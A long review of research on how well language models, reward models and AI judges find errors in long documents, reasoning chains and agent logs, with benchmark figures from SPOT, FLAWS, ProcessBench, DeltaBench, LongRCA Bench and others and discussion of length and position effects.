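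Part of the gain may also come from having fewer images to look through. Duplicated or manipulated images make up 27 of the 54 errors outside equations and proofs, so they are probably a large share of the 36. With full papers, o3 found none of the duplications in four attempts, while GPT-4.1, which was much weaker overall, found 44%.

Another experiment shortened the papers by removing all the figures, then tested models on 48 errors that a reader can detect from the text alone. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.5% to 8.4%, but o3's fell from 34.6% to 25.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 13.7% to 6.9%. The stronger models apparently used the figures to understand the papers. In real documents, unlike in padding experiments, the material around an error is often useful, so shortening the input can also lower recall.

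### Planted errors and the number of guesses

SPOT is small because people had to confirm every error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors automatically in papers from ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages to undermine one of those claims.

One of the papers argues that reviewers can cheat by bidding to review each other's work. In the original formula, a bid doubled the reviewer's score for a paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid added only 0.1, which is often too little for the cheating to work. The changed formula looks reasonable on its own, so a reader has to compare it with the paper's conclusions to spot the error.

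The model that wrote the errors discarded those it judged too obvious, then searched each altered paper and discarded any error it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. The final benchmark has 713 errors.

Five models then read the altered papers and each returned up to ten suspicious excerpts, with the most serious first. The table shows, in percent, how often the error was among a model's first one, three, six or ten excerpts.

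| Model | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | Typical number returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 28.3 | 35.2 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 20.1 | 21.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 4 |

GPT-5 was 3.5 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with three guesses and 19.3 points ahead with ten. Much of its lead comes from making more guesses. Gemini usually stopped at four, although the prompt allowed ten, so a model's tendency to stop early can limit its list as much as the instructions do.

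If a critic names about five problems whether a paper has 10 pages or 50, its recall will fall in longer papers that contain more errors and more false candidates. This could look like an effect of length itself. FLAWS doesn't vary paper length, so it can't show how often this happens. A study of length needs to report how many errors each model listed, as well as how many it found.

The 39.1% also doesn't estimate the share of ordinary mistakes GPT-5 would find, because the filter kept the errors that one strong model had already missed. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had planted and 30.9% of those it had planted itself. However, the scoring was lenient, because an excerpt counted if it overlapped with the altered text or with another passage that the change had made wrong, even if the model's explanation was mistaken.

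### Where the planted errors were

Xi and colleagues counted the errors in each section of the papers before and after every filter, though they didn't break down the final scores by location. The last filter is itself a detection test, in which the inserting model was told that the paper contained an error of its own and searched for it, so the counts show how many errors it found in each section.

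Gemini found 51% of the errors in methods sections and 34% of those in experiments and results. GPT-5 found 56% and 39%. With hundreds of errors in each group, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Both models also found more than half of the errors in introductions, but there were only 40 introduction errors for Gemini and 17 for GPT-5.

Results usually come after methods, so the gaps fit the idea that models miss more errors late in a text. They fit equally well with Xi and colleagues' suggestion that errors in the results tend to be subtler. Nobody moved the same error from one section to another, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an error's position from that of its subtlety. Comparing naturally short and long texts has the same weakness, because the errors in them may also differ in how hard they are to see.

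### Adding text while the evidence stays the same

Padding experiments avoid this weakness because they lengthen the input without changing the evidence. The most careful ones ask models to answer questions rather than find errors. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (*Same Task, More Tokens*, 2024) pointed out that earlier benchmarks had changed the task along with the length, so a low score on long inputs could simply mean the task was harder.

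"Same Task, More Tokens" introduces 300 true-or-false questions, including the puzzle about Julie, Julian and Samantha, that each require combining facts from two key paragraphs. It keeps the question and key paragraphs the same and adds irrelevant text, lengthening the input from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing gives 50%, so if the models guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the share they could work out fell from about 84% to 36%.

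Levy and colleagues also changed the padding and the placement to see what was doing the harm:

- In one version, the padding was just more copies of the two key paragraphs. There was nothing to search for and nothing to distract the model, but accuracy still fell, though less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than with irrelevant text.
- Most models did better when the key paragraphs were next to each other than when other text separated them. This suggests that distance matters for distributed inconsistencies too, but the gaps were random and the researchers didn't measure their effect.
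- Passages from books usually did more harm than paragraphs taken from similar questions. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with maths problems. The difference may be that Levy and colleagues removed any paragraph that mentioned the same people or things as the question, so the similar text didn't offer a rival answer.

As the inputs grew, some models also answered "false" more often, although half of the correct answers were "true". Others replied that the text didn't contain enough information. A critic with a similar bias might answer "no errors" more often for long documents. This would lower both its recall and its false alarm rate, and only a test that includes clean documents could reveal the change.

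*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* went further by checking that the models could still find the evidence. Each input had all the evidence in one block at the start, followed by filler and then the question. In a separate test, the models were asked to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

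Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the evidence came immediately before the question. In another version, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the filler, so it could use only the tokens from the short version, spaced further apart. Its accuracy still dropped, which false candidates can't explain.

The effect was much less consistent in the larger commercial models of the time. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on maths problems and 1.0 on general knowledge, while Gemini gained 6.2 on maths. Claude 3.5 fell 67.6 points to 14.6% on general knowledge. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Length alone can clearly hurt accuracy, but these results don't support a fixed penalty for every model and task.

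### Harder problems lose more

Newer models still do somewhat worse and reason less after irrelevant text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad maths problems, first alone and then after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, alone → after Shakespeare (%) | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 |
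| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 |

Gemini's drop is small enough to be chance, but all five models scored lower and wrote less. When the researchers ran 30 of the problems 50 times each on two of the models, scores fell mainly on the medium and hard problems and barely changed on the easy ones.

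Most of the missing reasoning was checking. When Qwen3-32B solved another set of maths problems with irrelevant text in the input, its reasoning up to the first possible answer became 12% shorter, while the reasoning after it became 36% shorter. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and let the model continue. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it, even though the reasoning up to that point was identical.

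These results suggest that length and difficulty may not be separate explanations, because length can hurt performance more when the task is hard. A critic might need little reasoning to notice an unclosed bracket in a long report, but miss a flawed calculation because it checked the figures less thoroughly than it would have on a single page. SPOT offers some indirect support, since o4-mini found more errors when Son and colleagues had it reason for longer. But none of the three padding experiments asked a model to find an error, and a document under review isn't irrelevant text that the model can ignore.

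## Can models find the first mistake in a long chain of reasoning or agent log?

When a model reasons or acts step by step, each step builds on earlier ones. A wrong number in a calculation spoils every line that uses it, unlike the unclosed bracket on page 17 of the ferry report, which does not affect page 18. It is therefore useful to know which line went wrong first.

Suppose a ferry makes 6 crossings a day with 45 passengers on each. Tickets cost £8, fuel costs £900 a day, and the harbour charges £300 a week. A model works out what each of the two owners earns in a five-day week.

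| Step | What the model writes | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passengers per day | 6 × 45 = 270 | 270 |
| 2. Ticket income per day | 270 × 8 = 2,060 | 2,160 |
| 3. After fuel | 2,060 − 900 = 1,160 | 1,260 |
| 4. Five days | 1,160 × 5 = 5,800 | 6,300 |
| 5. After the harbour fee | 5,800 − 300 = 5,500 | 6,000 |
| 6. Each owner's share | 5,500 ÷ 2 = 2,750 | 3,000 |

Five of the six amounts are wrong, but only step 2 contains a mistake. The other four wrong amounts come from correct arithmetic on a wrong number. A critic that compares each amount with the correct one will flag five steps, while one that checks only the arithmetic within each step will flag step 2. If the model had gone back at step 4 and corrected the error, step 2 would still be wrong but would no longer affect the final answer.

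A mistake could become easier or harder to find as the text grows. More of the later steps look odd, so a critic has more chances to notice that something is wrong, but it could also wrongly identify one of those steps as the origin.

### The first wrong step in a short solution

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the earliest error in a solution to a maths problem. Asking only for the earliest error avoids disputes over later steps that follow correctly from a wrong number. The test has 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open models, to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. The model being tested must name the first wrong step or say that every step is correct, which is true of about a third of the solutions.

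Their F1 score differs from the one defined earlier. It takes the formula that usually combines precision and recall and applies it to accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on fully correct solutions. A critic that identifies the right step in 50% of the faulty solutions and accepts 90% of the correct ones scores about 64%. A critic that always answers "no errors" scores zero. GPT-4o scored 61.9%, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9%.

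Even a model from 2024 was good at finding the first mistake when the text was short. The solutions average five to nine steps, depending on the source of the problems, and most errors come early. The results therefore don't show whether a critic would find a mistake in step 80 of 150.

Checking the steps matters because a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Among solutions that reached the correct answer, 51.8% of those for the hardest problems contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% of those for the school exercises.

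### Long reasoning chains

Reasoning models write much longer chains of steps before they answer. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 such chains. They come from three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, cover maths, programming, science and general reasoning, and average 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, about 16 on average, and human annotators marked the sections that contained errors.

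A critic has to list every faulty section in a chain. He et al. calculate an F1 score from recall and precision for each chain, then average the scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 40.8%, with average recall of 57.2% and average precision of 37.4%. Calculating F1 from those two averages would give 45.2%. The reported score is lower because high recall on one chain can't make up for low precision on another.

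The table also shows how often, in percent, a critic found the first error in a chain and how often it found any error.

| Critic | F1 | First error | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.8 | 57.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 36.9 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.4 | 29.9 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 42.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 11.7 |

Each of the four stronger critics found an error but not the first one in 11 to 14% of chains (the difference between the last two columns), mistaking a consequence for the cause. Critics much more often found no error at all, as GPT-4o did in about half the chains.

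The o1 models did worse than GPT-4o on DeltaBench, the reverse of the ProcessBench result. o1-mini's F1 score was 19.9%. He et al. found that o1-preview tended to assume a chain was correct without checking it thoroughly. That habit lowers scores more on DeltaBench, because the researchers selected chains that automatic checks had marked as wrong. DeltaBench therefore can't measure how often a model would report an error in a correct chain.

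Critics did worse on longer chains. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did well on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but the scores of all five critics in this comparison fell markedly between 4,000 and 7,000 tokens. These lengths are far below the models' context limits. Reward models, which score one section at a time, were steadier across lengths, though the best had an F1 score of only 29.2%.

As with FIND, length may not be the cause, since longer chains probably come from harder problems. They also give the critic more sections to choose from. If a chain has one faulty section, a random guess finds it 20% of the time among five sections and 3% among 30. Nobody tested whether the critic would still find the same error after a short chain was padded.

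The reasoning models were also worse at judging their own chains. DeepSeek-R1's F1 score was 33% on chains from other models and 21% on its own. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 22% to 17%, and QwQ-32B-Preview from 20% to 16%. A model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. DeepSeek-R1's errors may also be subtler than those of the other two models, in which case any critic would do worse on its chains. Comparing several critics on the same chains would help separate these explanations.

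The chains themselves contain some evidence that models struggle to catch their own mistakes. Reasoning models often recheck their work, but in 67.8% of the chains that He and colleagues sampled for this analysis, none of the rechecks was effective.

### What counts as the first mistake in an agent log

An agent's log records its plans, actions and results, and often messages between several agents with different roles. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains logs of 1,140 failed runs from five sources. Travel planning accounts for 685 of them, and the rest involve software repair, terminal commands, web browsing, and services with many tools. The errors occurred naturally. The logs average 156 steps, and half have at least 48 steps after the mistake that annotators chose as the cause of the failure.

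A critic has to name that step, which the researchers call the root cause. They define it as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error, provided the error contributed to the failure and nobody repaired it before the end. Later steps that only pass the error on don't count. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second agent follows it, the instruction is the root cause.

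One 223-step log shows how hard this can be. A traveller wanted a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for no more than $1,200:

- At step 72, a search returned a list of places to stay. The prices were per night, but the search result didn't specify this.
- At step 73, the accommodation agent recorded the first property as "$483 for 2 nights". At step 74, it made the same mistake with the property it later recommended, recording $317 as the price for both nights.
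- A planning agent built the budget on the $317, and a checking agent approved it.
- Near the end, a manager agent corrected a different sum in the budget, from $357 to $257, but left the accommodation price alone.

Two nights actually cost $634. With flights at $596, the trip came to $1,230 before food, so it was over budget. The human reference answer is step 73. A critic that named step 74, where the agent misread the price of the property it chose, would get no credit under exact-match scoring.

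Even calling this mistake decisive is a matter of judgment. The travel benchmark's automatic evaluator had failed the itinerary on common-sense rules and never ran its budget test. The annotators had access to the evaluator's result and the pricing rule, while the critics received only the log, which included the user's request.

### How often critics name the right step

Zhang and colleagues compared their own method, RCTA, with five existing ones. All six used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the percentage of the time that each method named the responsible role, the exact step, and a step within five steps of it.

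| Method | Role | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once: reads the whole log | 26.2 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| Step by step: scans the log in order | 22.2 | 5.3 | 16.9 |
| Binary search: repeatedly halves the log | 23.0 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| ECHO: several analyses vote | 27.5 | 13.2 | 24.7 |
| FALAT: traces which steps depend on which | 19.0 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| RCTA | 51.1 | 24.1 | 37.4 |

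All five existing methods were worse at naming the role than a simple rule that doesn't read the log. The rule always names the role most often at fault in each source, and it would be right 40.3% of the time. It has an advantage because it uses frequencies from the test set itself, but the comparison still shows that a role score of 27.5% is poor.

RCTA combines splitting the log with a search for the relevant parts:

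1. The software cuts the log into segments of at most 80 new steps. The model summarises each segment and lists suspicious steps.
2. The model combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run, and the software retrieves the original text of up to 80 suspicious steps.
3. If the log records an instruction that came before a suspicious step, the software adds it.
4. The model decides whether the error was already in the instruction or arose when an agent carried it out, then names the root cause.

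Even when the limited set of excerpts RCTA retrieved contained the right step, the model picked that step less than half the time. In a separate test on 200 runs, the text retrieved for the final decision contained the right step in 63.0% of runs, but the method named that step in only 28.0%. Similarly, the models tested in SPOT missed many errors in scientific papers even when they had the right page.

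Switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, helped each of the existing methods more than it helped RCTA. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, with an equal number from each source, the share of exact answers rose from 7.5% to 17.0% when the model read the whole log at once. With RCTA, the share rose from 27.0% to 30.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3 scored 11.0% with the whole log and 31.5% with RCTA.

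RCTA's answers also varied from run to run. When the researchers ran the procedure three times on 30 logs, any two runs gave the same step for only 50% to 57% of the logs.

### Accuracy by length

Zhang and colleagues divided the logs into five groups by number of steps. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for three of the six methods.

| Steps in the log | All at once | ECHO | RCTA |
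|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| 64–129 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 18.5 |
| 130–172 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 173–220 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 18.6 |
| 221–728 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 23.6 |

Every method did best on the shortest logs. With the whole log as input, the model almost never identified the right step in logs longer than 172 steps. RCTA's score fell about 16 points from the first length group to the second but did not decline steadily after that.

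The groups also contain different kinds of task. The web and service logs average fewer than 60 steps, while the software-repair logs average 287. RCTA did best on software repair, where 38.3% of its answers were exact. This probably explains why its score rises again in the longest group.

Comparing logs from the same source removes some of this difference. In travel planning, the largest source, the all-at-once method was right on 10.1% of the shortest third of logs by text length and 1.3% of the longest third. With about 228 logs in each group, this drop is unlikely to be chance. RCTA fell only from 21.5% to 17.5%, which could be chance. All six methods also did worse on the longest service logs than on the shortest, but each of those groups has only 36 logs. In web browsing and software repair, the pattern depended on the method.

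These comparisons are better evidence of a length effect, but even within one source, a long log may come from a harder task or from an agent that got lost and tried many things.

The number of steps after the mistake had no consistent effect on detection. In travel planning, RCTA found 16.3% of the root causes that had at most 16 steps after them and 21.4% of those with 88 or more. In software repair, its score fell from 53.5% to 30.2% as the number of later steps grew.

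The methods did much better on Who&When, an older set of 184 logs with a median length of 10 steps, compared with 145 in LongRCA Bench. Using the same model, the five existing methods named the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of cases on Who&When and 2.8% to 13.2% on LongRCA Bench. RCTA scored 41.8% on Who&When and 24.1% on LongRCA Bench. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two sets also differ in their tasks and in how the agents work together, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

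Part of the gap arises because a random guess has a 10% chance of being right in a 10-step log but a 0.7% chance in a 145-step log. The score that accepts answers within five steps is even harder to compare, because a guess in the middle of a 10-step log is always within five steps of the right answer.

### When people disagree about the answer

Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science graduate students read the logs, typically for 30 to 40 minutes each. When two students independently read the same log, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of 310 pairs, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Only about a sixth of the mismatched answers were within five steps of each other, so students who chose different steps usually disagreed about what had gone wrong.

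A score of 24.1% therefore looks less bad than it would if people almost always agreed. For a rough estimate, suppose each annotator independently finds the right step with probability *q*, and two annotators who are wrong never choose the same step. Two annotators then agree with probability *q*². If *q*² is 0.403, *q* is about 0.63.

With perfect reference answers, a critic as good as a typical annotator would score about 63%. If each reference answer came from a single annotator, the same critic would score about 40%, and even a perfect critic would score 63%. The actual reference answers fall between these two cases in quality. In the main round of annotation, 747 of 1,041 logs had only one usable annotation. However, experts settled disagreements on the others, and a final check covered every log and removed unclear cases. RCTA scores below a typical annotator under either assumption,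 but the gap is much smaller than the 76% of answers marked wrong might suggest.

The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores. The researchers took 294 logs with several annotations and scored all six methods 10,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen person's answer for each log. RCTA came first every time, averaging 23.5% against 17.6% for ECHO.

Disagreement among annotators could also distort the measured effect of length. They may find it harder to agree on the cause of a failure in a long log, which would make the reference answers for long logs less reliable. A critic would then score lower on long logs even if it judged them as well as short ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report agreement by length, so readers can't correct for this effect.

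Annotators can disagree about short texts too. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, the first three experts to read a faulty solution all chose the same step only 47.8% of the time, although these solutions average fewer than nine steps. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three experts out of five agreed. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably removes some of the hardest cases.

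Some logs contain several mistakes. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined TRAIL, a collection of agent logs in which annotators marked every error they found. Of 143 logs, 81% contained more than one marked error, and the average was about four. Choosing one of these errors as the cause requires a rule, and another reasonable rule could select a different error.

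### Scoring well without reading the log

A benchmark's rule for choosing the correct answer can also make that answer easy to guess. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with position rules, which always pick the first, middle or last step regardless of the log's content. They applied these rules to several benchmarks, including runs of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers.

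The table shows the best position rule for five sets of logs, alongside a method that reads the run and the best published result where there is one. Scores are the percentage of answers that are exactly right.

| Set of logs | Best position rule | Method that reads the run | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, Llama 3.1 8B | Last step: 96 | 12 | – |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 3.1 8B | Last step: 88 | 53 | – |
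| τ-bench airline, Llama 3.1 70B | Last step: 67 | 31 | – |
| Who&When, written by hand | Last step: 12 | 17 | 28 |
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | First step: 16 | 30 | 52 |

In most of the τ-bench failures, the agent gave up and passed the customer to a human. No single step had made the goal unreachable, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. A critic that pointed to an earlier misunderstanding would be marked wrong, even if its explanation was more useful.

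They then looked for decisive steps that didn't depend on this convention. They replayed the agent's changes to the database to find the first one after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. Only 66 of the 8B model's 596 failures had such a step. On failures with such a step, the position rules did little better than random guessing.

The wording of the instructions matters for the same reason. Mistral Small, used as a judge, named the labelled step in 41% of the 8B model's airline failures. When the instructions defined the decisive step as the point of giving up, its score rose to 85%. Many of its earlier errors therefore came from using a different definition of the decisive step rather than from misreading the logs. Its new score was still slightly below that of the rule that always named the last step.

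Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the best position rule's score from a method's accuracy. To avoid choosing the rule with hindsight, they select it on a random half of the logs, score it on the other half, and repeat this over many splits. They audited 30 comparisons between a method and its position rule, and the method was clearly better in only six after they corrected for the number of comparisons. All six involved models judging maths solutions on ProcessBench, where position rules score close to zero.

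Some of the progress on agent logs remains after the correction. The best published score on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When is more than three times that of its position rule. But on one part of that benchmark, the best result in the original paper was lower than the score from always naming the last step. Zhang and colleagues compare their role scores with a constant guess but don't do the same for their exact-step scores, although this would be easy to calculate from the published answers.

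Length can also indicate that a run failed. In a larger set of customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that failed runs tended to have more steps. When one failed and one successful run were picked at random, the failed run had more steps about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A Mistral judge that read the transcripts scored only 43% on the same measure, and its verdicts were useless because it called 99% of the runs failures. A critic that simply flagged long logs as failures could therefore appear skilled on a test like this.

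These habits make position effects hard to measure in logs. If most labelled mistakes are at the end, a critic that favours the end will seem better at finding late mistakes than early ones, regardless of its ability to detect them. Experimenters can separate ability from habit in a document by moving the same bracket to another page. But to move a mistake from step 100 to step 10 of a log, they would have to rerun the agent from step 10, because the mistake would change the steps that follow.

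## Do reward models and AI judges miss errors by length and position too?

A critic's list of errors usually goes to someone who can check it. A reward model only scores or ranks answers, and developers often use these scores or rankings to train another model. An error the reward model misses can affect what the other model learns without anyone reading the answer that contained it.

### Two kinds of reward model

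One kind of reward model, the classifier, is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number as the score. The layer computes this score from the model's internal state at the last token, because only that state can include information from the whole question and answer.

Developers train classifiers on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. If *r*₁ is the score of the better answer and *r*₂ the score of the worse one, training minimises

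−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This loss is 0.31 when the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, and 1.31 when the scores are swapped. Training therefore raises the better answer's score relative to the worse one's, but it never requires the classifier to identify what was wrong with the worse answer.

The other kind, the generative reward model, writes its verdict as text. Any chatbot can do this when prompted to grade an answer or pick the best of several, and people call a chatbot used this way an AI judge. It can also write out its reasoning before deciding.

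*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 reward models, including both classifiers and judges, on long answers. The best classifier and the best judge scored almost the same, at 74.9% and 74.6%. On maths answers, most classifiers scored around 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%. The researchers attributed its higher score to its written reasoning.

### One false statement in two matched answers

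The same paper includes a needle test for reward models. Huang and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. They picked 100 instructions that call for long answers. They left out maths, because an inserted error would disrupt the reasoning.
2. Gemini 2.5 wrote eight answers to each instruction, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long.
3. They spread insertion points evenly through each answer, one for every 1,000 tokens.
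4. At each point, they made two copies of the answer. One received a false statement or a harmful phrase, and the other received a similar statement that was true or harmless.

An answer of 1,000 tokens has one insertion point and an answer of 8,000 tokens has eight. With two types of error, the number of pairs is

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2 = 100 × 36 × 2 = 7,200.

This count also implies that each pair tests a single error. The paper says that the number of insertions grows with length to keep their density constant, which could mean that the longest answers contain eight errors at once, but that design would give only 1,600 pairs.

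The matched insertion controls for fluency. If the researchers added "The north terminal opened in 1887" to only one copy of an answer about the ferry company, the sentence might interrupt a paragraph about ticket prices, and a reward model could reject that copy for reading badly without noticing the wrong date. When the other copy has the correct sentence, "The north terminal opened in 1987", in the same place, both paragraphs are interrupted and only the date differs.

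### Two different patterns

Huang and colleagues ran the test on one judge, GPT-4o, and one classifier, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the answers grew. It was also less accurate when the error was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end. The classifier was less affected by length, but it was more accurate when the error was towards the end.

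Both models date from 2024, and newer versions have replaced them. The researchers present the results as heat maps, without an overall figure for the size of either pattern. Each combination of length, position and error type has about 100 pairs, so a score of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Other classifiers may behave differently. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the correct option's position in a list affected every reward model it tested, but the models didn't all favour the same position.

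The accuracy figures also don't measure how much an error changes the score. If an early false statement lowers a classifier's score by 0.01 and a late one lowers it by 1, both count as correct verdicts. But real answers differ in many ways at once, so a drop of 0.01 would rarely determine which one scores higher. The classifier's steady accuracy across lengths may therefore be less useful in practice than it looks.

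In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence in Wikipedia texts of up to 19 sentences and asked seven models to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each altered text was to the original. GPT-4o's scores were up to 5.3 points lower when the change was in the first half than when it was in the second, and Gemma 4's were up to 6.0 points lower. For the other five models the difference was at most about one point, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no position effect. So an AI judge can avoid a strong position bias, at least in short texts. But the models had the original to compare with, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed the change without it.

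All seven models gave higher scores to longer texts. This makes sense when measuring similarity, because one sentence is a smaller part of a longer text. It would be a bad way to grade answers, because a wrong dose in a medical answer is just as dangerous with 18 correct sentences around it.

### Why a classifier might favour late errors

Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's bias comes from its training pairs. Both texts in a pair start with the same instruction and differ only after it, so the classifier may learn to focus on the later part. They didn't test this explanation. They found that the length of the training answers made little difference to accuracy, but they didn't vary where the answers in a pair differed.

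The explanation also seems incomplete. All the planted errors came after the instruction, so ignoring the instruction wouldn't favour the end of an answer over its beginning. To produce that bias, the training answers would have to differ mostly near their ends. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this pattern in maths answers.

Evidence from more general data points the other way. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) used the preference data that Skywork published with this version of its classifier, and trained reward models to give a meaningful score at every token instead of only the last. One based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better answer 84.7% of the time when given only the first half of each answer, and 92.5% of the time when given the whole. The first halves must therefore usually differ enough to show which answer is better,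 though the difference could be in style rather than errors.

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) attributes reward models' weak attention to early tokens to the causal mask. When Zang hid increasing amounts of each short dialogue from the front, a classifier's accuracy stayed stable until about 80% was hidden. But each text began with a prompt that both answers shared, so hiding it removed nothing that distinguished them. The mask is also an unlikely cause, since on its own it favours early tokens.

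These results may be compatible because clues to which answer is better usually recur throughout the answers. If the ending alone is often enough to tell which is better, a classifier that computes its score at the last token can do well in training by relying on nearby text. This too is a guess. Training on pairs that differ in only one randomly placed sentence would show whether the bias disappears.

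### Scoring one answer or choosing among several

Judges did much worse on *Long-form RewardBench* when they scored each answer separately than when they compared all the answers and chose the best. The table shows the percentage of cases in which judges rated the preferred answer best.

| Judge | Scoring each answer | Choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8 | 73.6 |
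| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7 | 69.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.1 | 60.9 |

The paper also gives Claude Opus 4 a total of 58.9% for scoring and 74.4% for choosing. The 58.9% can't be right, because it should be the average of five task scores that range from 66.4% to 82.5%. If those task scores are correct, Opus 4 did about equally well at scoring and choosing.

Part of the gap comes from ties. Outside maths, each case has one preferred answer and three rejected ones, and a judge fails if it gives any rejected answer the same score as the preferred one. Suppose a judge never scores a rejected answer above the preferred one, but each rejected answer has a 30% chance of tying with it. The judge would pass only 34% of cases (0.7³). Ties probably explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.3% on answers based on retrieved documents, below the 25% expected from picking at random.

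Judges also tend to reuse the same few scores, which makes ties more likely. Aksoy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o's scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76 when the altered sentence contained a negation. Huang and colleagues don't count ties separately in their main results, so it isn't clear how much of the gap ties explain.

The description of the needle test doesn't specify whether GPT-4o scored the copies separately or compared them side by side. If it scored them separately, ties could also account for some of its decline with length. Comparing them side by side would have been easier, because it could look for the one statement that differed.

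### Judges on longer answers

Most labels in the main part of *Long-form RewardBench* come from GPT-4o, with checks by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that testing AI judges against these labels is circular. The objection doesn't apply to the needle test, because the planted error determines the right verdict.

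LongJudgeBench compares AI judges with human experts on answers that average about 9,250 tokens. The best setup, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. Qwen3-Max gave one 12,000-token chemistry answer a score of 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Only a few sentences of that answer addressed the question.

They sorted the answers in each of six datasets into four groups by length and tested four recent judges. Accuracy generally fell with length in three datasets: a new set of research reports, scientific surveys, and long reasoning analyses. It peaked in the second-shortest group for an older set of research reports, and it didn't fall consistently for creative writing or medical reviews. As in FIND, the longer texts may also have been harder for other reasons. The experts mostly judged overall quality, so the results provide little evidence about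 whether a judge would notice a particular error.

The decline can be steeper when the source document is long. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to choose the better of two answers about a source text. Most did well with sources under 1,000 tokens, but by about 4,000 tokens all four had fallen below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, so it must have failed to give usable verdicts. Some of the decline therefore comes from models not following the required format, which Tang and colleagues found was common with long inputs.

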